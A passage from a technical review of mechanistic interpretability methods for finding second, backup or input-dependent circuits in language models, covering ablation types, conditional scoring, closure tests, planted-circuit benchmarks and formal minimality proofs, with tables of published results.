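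Rephrasing variance is the kind of variance most relevant to secondary circuits. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared their edges. When GPT-2 small had to match verbs to singular or plural subjects, the sentence templates fell into two groups that shared almost no edges with each other, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks, including IOI. Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, Wu and colleagues argue that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal".

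Training models with fewer non-zero weights made the circuits for different templates overlap more, but it also increased the overlap between circuits for different tasks, so it did not clearly solve the problem.

Noise is unlikely to explain the two groups, because the circuits within each group agree with one another. But the main evidence concerns which edges matter, so we can infer little from it about whether a circuit from one group would work on the other group's prompts. In one case, Wu and colleagues patched in a circuit from another prompt to make plural verbs more likely, and singular verbs became more likely instead. A single failure can't show that the two groups of templates use different mechanisms.

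### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the circuit found for a copying task varies with how common the words in the prompt are. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. The rule is the same whichever words the prompt contains. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

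The edges seemed specialised. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, although the difference in IoU was only 0.013 to 0.032. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also bigger.

To find out whether these differences mattered, the researchers started with a core of edges that appeared in all five conditions. They added the edges found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy improved, both on that condition and on the others:

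transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

Edges that served only rare words would have a transfer efficiency near 0, and edges that helped equally everywhere would have one of 1. These are the gains in accuracy, as fractions of all prompts:

| Model | Own condition | Other conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
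| Pythia-160M | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

Adding the same number of random edges gained at most 0.03. The supposedly specialised edges had a real effect, but they had it on every band. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits look specialised but tests show no matching difference in what they do. Only 1% to 2% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three runs, which suggests that ACDC was selecting among interchangeable edges.

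A negative result like this could also mean that the test is too weak. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two known mechanisms. After one cue, the model must copy a word from the prompt, and after another it must use a memorised table. Ablations in six of these models confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that using the table depended on MLPs. The original test then gave a transfer efficiency of about zero (−0.06), so it can detect separate mechanisms, at least when they differ as much as these.

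Another of their tests is less convincing. They copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time. But this worked best in late layers, where the model may already have computed the answer. Copying can then transfer the answer even if the model computes the answers to the two prompts in different ways.

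A small advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 also remains for the edges' own condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to resample ablation because it disappears under zero ablation. But zero ablation left the three largest models almost unable to do the task. Under mean ablation, the advantage was larger in those three models, at about 0.05 to 0.07, but not statistically significant. Weak specialisation therefore remains possible.

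The test also depends on cutting individual edges. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. When the researchers did this, the accuracy of the shared core rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, enough to make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete.

"One mechanism" in the paper's title does not mean one pathway. The researchers say their results are consistent with the model having several independent pathways but do not show that it does. Ablating a circuit reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero in all 75 cases. This is evidence against a completely separate backup pathway, but not against one that shares an essential edge with the circuit.

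These results also do not refute Wu and colleagues, who changed the sentence template rather than word frequency. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement and found transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99%, but again varied only word frequency. The IoU between frequency bands was 0.54 to 0.84, far above the near-zero overlap between template groups in GPT-2 small. Changing the template may alter the computation more than changing the words does.

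### IOI with an extra name

In a 2024 study of the IOI circuit, new wording required no new heads. On prompts with an extra "Mary", the isolated circuit outscores the full model because of an artefact that Nainani and colleagues named S2 hacking, after the second mention of the subject. They then looked for the circuits that the intact model uses on these prompts.

| Prompt | Heads | Edges | Circuit's logit difference | Model's logit difference |
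|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26 | 110 | 3.12 | 3.48 |
| Second "Mary" | 26 | 120 | 1.62 | 2.12 |
| Third "Mary" | 26 | 130 | 0.97 | 1.23 |

The new circuits kept all the original heads and edges. The extra edges carry the repeated "Mary" to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads.

The reuse may be less complete than it looks. The search started from the original circuit and measured one head at a time, so it could have missed redundant heads. The new circuits also leave more than a fifth of the model's logit difference unexplained.

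The same heads can also behave differently from prompt to prompt, so a result can depend on the prompt even when the model doesn't switch to another circuit. Previous-token head 2.2, for example, attends more strongly to whichever name comes first. With two mentions of each name, the model's logit difference was 2.83 when "Mary" came first and 1.20 when "John" did.

S2 hacking exposes a weakness in transfer tests too. A test that counts only a shortfall in performance as failure, like the one Rai and colleagues used, would treat the transfer as successful, even though the original circuit succeeded only because the ablation had hidden the extra name.

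### The same components in different tasks

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of components. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its prompts.

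They measured consistency as the share of each prompt's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they zero-ablated the task's own circuit and compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits. These are the results with EAP-IG:

| Parts of the circuit | Consistency (median) | Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
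| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

For circuits made of heads and whole MLPs, ablating another task's circuit did about as much harm as ablating the task's own. Relevance patching, a second scoring method, showed a similar contrast, with extra losses of 5.4 points for heads and MLPs and 26.8 points for neurons.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the six circuits had 17 components in common, 14 of them whole MLPs. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, and zeroing all of them may destroy whatever each task needs, so this overlap does not mean that addition and IOI share a mechanism.

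Neurons separate the tasks much better, but few of them recur across prompts of the same task. The model may use different pathways on different prompts, or the scoring method may pick different members of a group of similar neurons. Consistency scores cannot distinguish these explanations. Neuron circuits are also not always causally important, since ablating the IOI circuit left IOI accuracy unchanged.

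The circuits depended more on the scoring method than on the task. Li and Subramani report an average IoU of 0.56 between the circuits of heads and MLPs that EAP-IG found for different tasks, but only 0.23 between the circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task.

### When a difference counts

Different edges are not evidence of different mechanisms unless a functional test separates them. Edge overlap is a poor substitute for that test. In the study by Rai and colleagues, the median intersection over union (IoU) was 0.54 for pairs of variants that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. These differences are too small to classify a single pair reliably.

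Those seven pairs are the best candidates here for input-dependent pathways, because each circuit fails on the other's prompts. The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret. Bayat Makou and colleagues saw a similar imbalance in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. They attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the common-word circuits. Size can't explain the one-way pairs directly, because Rai and colleagues compared circuits with the same number of edges. But a harder variant may need more edges than an easier one, so a circuit of fixed size could include all the edges the easy variant needs and only some of those the hard one needs. Testing the same pairs at several circuit sizes would show whether the failures persist once both circuits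 are large enough.

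## What the cases share, and how to test for a second circuit

Most circuit searches change one component at a time in an otherwise intact model and average the effect over all the prompts. The pathways missed so far all scored low on this measurement, but for different reasons. Changing one duplicate has little effect because the other still works, a backup does little until another pathway fails, the parts of an additive pathway can each score below the cut-off, and averaging lowers the score of a pathway that is active on only some prompts. Each problem needs its own test, so a researcher has to combine several.

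### Which test reveals which arrangement

In the table, conditional scoring means ablating a known circuit and then scoring every other component again.

| Pathways | Single ablation | Denoising | Gradient scores | Joint ablation | Conditional scoring | Grouping by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | No: the other copy still gives the answer | Yes: restoring one copy is enough | Often no: the output is at its ceiling, so the gradient is flat | Yes: the answer fails once both are gone | Yes: the second copy matters once the first is gone | No: both copies work on every prompt |
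| Backup | No: it does little while the main pathway works | No: it has nothing useful to restore | No: its output hardly differs between the clean and corrupted prompts | Yes, if the set includes the main pathway | Yes: its effect grows | No: it is inactive on every prompt |
| Additive | Only if each part's share exceeds the cut-off | Only if each part's share exceeds the cut-off | Only if each part's share exceeds the cut-off | Yes, but with no interaction effect | No: its effect stays the same | No: the shares are similar on every prompt |
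| Input-dependent | Only if its prompts are common enough | Only if its prompts are common enough | Only if its prompts are common enough | Only if its prompts are common enough | No, unless it can take over other prompts | Yes: it scores high in its own group |

Real pathways can be mixtures of these clean cases. The backup heads in GPT-2 small, for example, already supply part of the answer in the intact model.

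Grouping the inputs should come first, because averaging across them dilutes the measured effect of an input-dependent pathway in all the other tests. Joint ablation and conditional scoring reveal both duplicates and backups but don't distinguish them, so a researcher also has to measure what the second pathway does in the intact model.

### Step 1: fix the behaviour and the metric

Before searching, the researcher should write down the prompts, the metric, the type of ablation and how much of the behaviour must survive to count as a second circuit. If these choices are made afterwards, the researcher can nearly always find a combination that produces one. The logit difference is a better metric than accuracy, because a circuit can score well on accuracy by giving the right answer only a slightly higher logit. If the answer has several parts, as in arithmetic, the researcher should compare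 the right answer with more than one wrong answer.

The search, the choice between candidates and the final test also each need their own set of prompts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four search methods 30 times on each of fourteen tasks, producing 1,680 circuits. Among circuits of equal size from the same method, the more faithful ones sometimes performed worse on new prompts. A high faithfulness score on the prompts used for selection is therefore weak evidence for a second circuit.

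### Step 2: remove the first circuit and measure what survives

The researcher finds the first circuit with any standard method, then ablates all of it in the full model and measures how much of the behaviour is left.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this into a statistical test called independence. If the circuit alone produces the behaviour, the full model's score on a prompt should be independent of the score the model gets with the circuit removed. The test measures how strongly the two scores depend on each other across prompts, then shuffles the pairings many times to estimate how much dependence would arise by chance.

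The paper has two more strict tests. For equivalence, the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often. For minimality, removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to it. These are the results for six circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list (compiled network) | passed | passed | passed |
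| Computing a proportion (compiled network) | passed | passed | passed |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (small transformer) | failed | passed | passed |
| Python documentation (small transformer) | failed | failed | passed |
| IOI (GPT-2 small) | failed | failed | failed |
| Choosing a later year (GPT-2 small) | failed | failed | failed |

So in GPT-2 small, removing either circuit leaves something related to the task. It need not be a working second circuit, since a circuit would also fail the test if a few leftover fragments made the remaining model's score rise and fall with the full model's. A circuit could also pass when the remaining model still does the task. If that model did equally well on every prompt, its score would be constant and so would not vary with the full model's. It is therefore important to report the remaining model's score as well as the test result. Passing the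 independence test is weaker evidence than failing it, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses a real dependence.

A circuit that contains duplicates can fail a minimality test, because removing either duplicate alone changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about 50% of those in the circuit that handles years, with little effect on faithfulness. Those edges may be unnecessary, or they may be duplicates.

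Surprisingly, replacing activations with ones from corrupted prompts did more damage in either of the two GPT-2 circuits than in the whole model. Zero ablation did not have this effect.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, offer a reason why ablation can exaggerate damage. Replacing a component's output deletes information about the prompt, but it can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Their method replaces the output with whichever constant does the least harm:

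optimal constant = the value of a that minimises the average gap between the intact model's output and its output with the component set to a

Li and Janson find this constant by gradient descent. For the median component in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. All four methods remove the same information, so they attribute the extra damage from the other three to spoofing.

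A second circuit could look broken because of spoofing, where the ablated components send misleading values to a pathway that can otherwise do the task. Optimal ablation gives either circuit its best chance of working, because it replaces the ablated components' outputs with constants chosen to help the remaining model. With 1,000 edges, the best IOI circuits were 62% closer to the full model's output under optimal ablation than under mean ablation. But the chosen constants might put a pathway into a state that it never reaches in normal use. Survival under optimal ablation therefore shows that the remaining components can do the task, but a separate test has to establish whether they normally do.

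### Step 3: search what remains

The search should continue even if nothing survives. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a toy network in which the survival test would fail. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = 0

The output is the XOR of all six components. Two equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂. Component v₁ alone is therefore a perfectly faithful circuit. But v₂ and v₄ together also compute x₂, and so do v₃ and v₅. Removing v₁ still makes the output always 0, as if no other circuit existed, because the two pairs cancel each other when they run together. Components of language models can also work against each other, as the negative name movers do.

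The researcher can search the remainder in several ways. Deleting the first circuit's edges is the strictest, but it excludes any second circuit that needs one of them. A penalty for reusing edges allows some sharing. Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues tested on the backup heads, keeps the first circuit ablated and gives each remaining component a score:

conditional score = size of its effect with the first circuit ablated − size of its effect in the intact model

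The effect is how ablating the component changes the model's output for all possible next tokens. Even an important component scores 0 if it matters equally in both states.

Cost is the main reason to score components this way. These are the numbers of evaluations for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, where one evaluation runs the model on a whole batch of prompts:

| Test | Evaluations |
|---|---|
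| Every single head | 144 |
| Every pair | 10,296 |
| Every set of three | 487,344 |
| Every set of eleven | about 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| Conditional scores for 141 heads | 284 |

The conditional sweep needs two evaluations for each of the 141 heads other than the name movers, plus one of the intact model and one with only the name movers ablated.

With 48 prompts, the sweep took Gong and colleagues 5.7 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, testing every pair of heads would take about three and a half minutes and every set of three nearly three hours, so both are practical in a model this small. Testing every set of eleven, the number of name movers and backups combined, would take too long. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the sweep took six minutes, and testing every pair would take about a day.

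The sweep ranked a documented IOI backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model.

### Step 4: compare the joint effect with the sum

The researcher now has a first circuit and a candidate second circuit, and needs to measure the damage from ablating each one alone and from ablating both together. These three measurements give the interaction effect. It was positive for the name movers and the backups, where ablating all eleven heads at once did 1.9 times the damage of the eleven single-head ablations added together.

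A clearly positive result means each group compensates when the other is broken. A result near zero fits either an additive pathway or a candidate unrelated to the first circuit. A negative result suggests the two are stages of one pathway, since breaking the second stage does little further harm once the first is broken.

A positive interaction can also arise without a second circuit. Removing many components may disrupt the model so badly that it fails at everything, and LayerNorm may rescale what remains. Gong and colleagues checked for rescaling by freezing the normalisation factors at their values in the intact model. The success rate of their ranking rose from 94% to 98%, so rescaling had not produced the result.

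To check whether general disruption could explain the result, they drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the name movers in the damage they caused, how far they shifted the output and their depth in the network. When they ablated these sets instead, a documented backup ranked above another head only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The method therefore found the backups because the name movers in particular were missing, not because of general disruption.

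Ablating the name movers together with the eight top-ranked heads changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by 0.14 in KL divergence, compared with 0.24 for the name movers with eight random heads. A candidate whose ablation harmed predictions on unrelated text as much as on the task would probably be a general-purpose part of the model.

### The closure test

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, made comparison with random sets into a standard test. Xu first grouped heads that tend to focus their attention on the same prompts, then ablated one group and compared the damage with that from five random sets of the same size. To pass this closure test, a group must do more damage than the random sets, and its ablation must raise the loss (the penalty for poor predictions), lower accuracy and lower the logit of the right token. These are the changes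 in loss:

| Model and text | Heads | Group ablated | Random sets, average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, repeated sequences | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | pass |
| Pythia 1B, repeated sequences | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | weak pass |
| OLMo 1B, ordinary text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | pass |
| Pythia 1B, ordinary text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | pass |
| OLMoE, ordinary text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | fail |

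OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, or experts. Xu found no meaningful groups of heads across all the prompts, but sorting the prompts by which experts they used revealed a group of heads on 637 of the 2,000 prompts, with a signal three standard deviations above what random sorting gave. However, ablating these heads improved the model's predictions on those prompts, and improved them even more on the rest. Sorting prompts can therefore produce a convincing statistical pattern without a circuit behind it, so researchers who do this still have to ablate the heads they find.

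In Pythia 1B on ordinary text, ablating the heads lowered the right token's logit by 3.0 but hardly changed the loss. Xu suggests that later pathways partly made up for the missing heads. A simpler possibility is that the ablation lowered the other logits too. Loss depends only on the differences between logits, so lowering every logit by 3.0 would leave it unchanged. Accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the heads matter, but only a joint ablation could show whether another pathway compensates.

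Five random sets are also too few, because a group with no special role has a one in six chance of doing more damage than any of them.

A real backup should fail the closure test in the intact model because ablating it has little effect, so the researcher has to ablate the first circuit before running the test. Other common checks have the same problem. *MechRL* (2026) accepts a circuit as genuine if it contains the components already identified by people, the behaviour collapses without it, and a random circuit of the same size does not work. A duplicate made of new components would fail the first two checks.

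### Step 5: check that the intact model uses the candidate

A candidate may work only because the rest of the model is ablated, so the researcher should measure its direct contribution to the logit difference in the intact model, with the first circuit ablated, and with the candidate running alone. A duplicate should contribute about the same amount in all three conditions, while a backup should contribute more when the first circuit is ablated. If the contribution changes sign, as it may for head 10.7 in the three-edge chain, the isolated circuit is probably an artefact.

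A more direct test for a backup is to ablate the first circuit while freezing the candidate's outputs at the values they had before the ablation. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight heads with the highest conditional scores in this way, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation between runs. Freezing should have little effect on a duplicate, because it already works at full strength before the ablation.

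A high conditional score is not enough without this step. In twelve further tests on several kinds of head, the scores agreed with the repair measured by freezing in eleven of them, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

The researcher should also damage the early stages of the first circuit. If the candidate second circuit also fails, it shares those stages and is only another way to finish the same computation.

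### Step 6: repeat with new prompts and another ablation

A second circuit should reappear when the researcher draws new prompts, rewords them and changes the type of ablation. If it appears only under zero ablation, a likely cause is the unusual state that zeroing activations puts the network in.

Some methods build repetition into the search. *CIRCUS* (2026) scores each edge by how often it appears as the pruning threshold varies, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search on 1,000 subsamples and leaves out neurons whose results are split. Both make a single circuit more reliable, but they can hide duplicates. If a search keeps one of two interchangeable edges at random, each edge appears in about half the runs, so a rule that requires a clear majority discards both. *The Parliament in the Model*, a summary by the developer of CIRCUS, acknowledges that unstable edges may belong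 to redundant pathways.

The researcher can look for such edges by checking which ones replace each other across runs. If two unrelated edges each appear in half the runs, they should appear together in about a quarter of the runs and both be absent from another quarter. If the edges are alternatives, nearly every run should contain exactly one of them. The same pattern between two groups of edges would be a good reason to test the groups by ablating them together.

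### Networks with a planted second circuit

None of these steps measures how often the whole procedure misses a second circuit. Researchers need to test the procedure on networks they know contain one to measure that.

The main benchmarks with known circuits are a poor source of test cases for second circuits. Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The resulting network follows the program, so it has a second route only if the programmer wrote one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that most compiled networks in one large collection had no interactions between components.

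*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 more realistic networks trained to follow known circuits, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. The training discourages redundancy in two ways. Swapping an activation inside the intended circuit must change the output as the circuit predicts, so a spare pathway that preserved the old answer would count as an error. Swapping an activation outside the circuit must leave the output unchanged. The one network not based on a Tracr program performs IOI using a simplified circuit with duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name-mover stages but no backups. A method could therefore get a perfect score on these networks without being able to find a backup.

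Even a planted circuit may not be the only correct answer. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) trained a hidden behaviour into eleven models, confining it to a chosen set of units in a small added component. Ablating the planted units removed the behaviour on every test prompt. Keeping only those units reproduced it in two of the eleven models, because some of them suppressed the behaviour once the other units were gone. In all eleven, though, some smaller selection of planted units reproduced the behaviour. The search found several equivalent circuits, some with units from outside the planted set. A benchmark that accepted only the planted list would have counted these as mistakes.

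Bayat Makou and colleagues came closer to what is needed by training transformers to copy after one cue and use a memorised table after another, which tests input-dependent pathways. A fuller benchmark would also plant duplicates, backups and additive pathways, and vary their strength and how many components they share with the first circuit. The researcher could then run the whole procedure and count the planted circuits it missed. Twenty networks would give only a rough estimate of how often the method misses circuits, because a method that found all twenty planted circuits could still have a true miss rate of up to 14% (at 95% confidence).

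### What a proof can guarantee

Hadad and colleagues use proof instead of sampling. Their software checks that a circuit stays close to the full model for every input in a continuous range, and for every value that the components outside the circuit can take as inputs vary over such a range.

They also distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using the XOR network from Step 3:

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
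|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit computes x₂ XOR x₁ XOR x₁, which equals x₂. Removing any one of its three components gives a wrong answer, but removing v₂ and v₃ together doesn't change the output, because they cancel each other. A search that tests one component at a time will therefore keep all three, including the two that aren't needed. With an OR gate, the same search makes the opposite error and removes a component that can produce the output on its own.

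Even the strongest guarantee does not make a circuit unique. Component v₁ alone is the smallest possible circuit, but v₂ and v₄ together form another circuit that shares no components with it.

The paper's more useful idea for finding redundancy is a blocking set, a set of components without which no circuit can be faithful. If a and b are duplicates, neither is a blocking set alone, but the two together are. Listing the blocking sets of two or more components would reveal duplicates directly. In their experiments, Hadad and colleagues listed blocking sets of up to three components and used them to calculate a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit.

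The calculation is valid only if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The XOR network breaks this rule, since v₁ works alone but v₁ and v₂ together do not. The rule holds, under certain conditions, when a circuit has to stay faithful whatever values the components outside it take. This requirement can also force duplicates into the circuit. Suppose the circuit contains only a, and the input carries no signal. If b can take the value it has when the signal is present, the output can be wrong, so b has to be in the circuit too.

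Hadad and colleagues tested these methods only on small image classifiers. Ordinary circuits, checked on sampled inputs, held up over the whole input range in 10% to 47% of cases, depending on the dataset. The certified circuits always held up and were only slightly larger. Finding an ordinary circuit took less than a second on average, and finding a certified one took 3 to 50 minutes. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification tools cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

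### What a negative result means

If a researcher completes all the steps and finds no second circuit, they can rule one out only within the limits of the search. For IOI, a justified conclusion might be: "On these 15 templates, no group of up to eight attention heads outside the first circuit supplies more than 10% of the logit difference, either in the intact model or after mean ablation of the first circuit."

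The size limits matter because a search with a cut-off can miss a pathway made of many weak parts. Naming attention heads matters because two pathways can run through different neurons of the same MLP, or through different parts of one head, so ablating the whole component removes both. Naming the templates matters because the model may use a different pathway for a different wording.

The conclusion should also state whether the search allowed the second circuit to share edges with the first. The search in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* did not allow this. A researcher who has also tested the procedure on planted circuits can report how often it found one of the stated size. Without that figure, a failed search might mean only that the method is weak.
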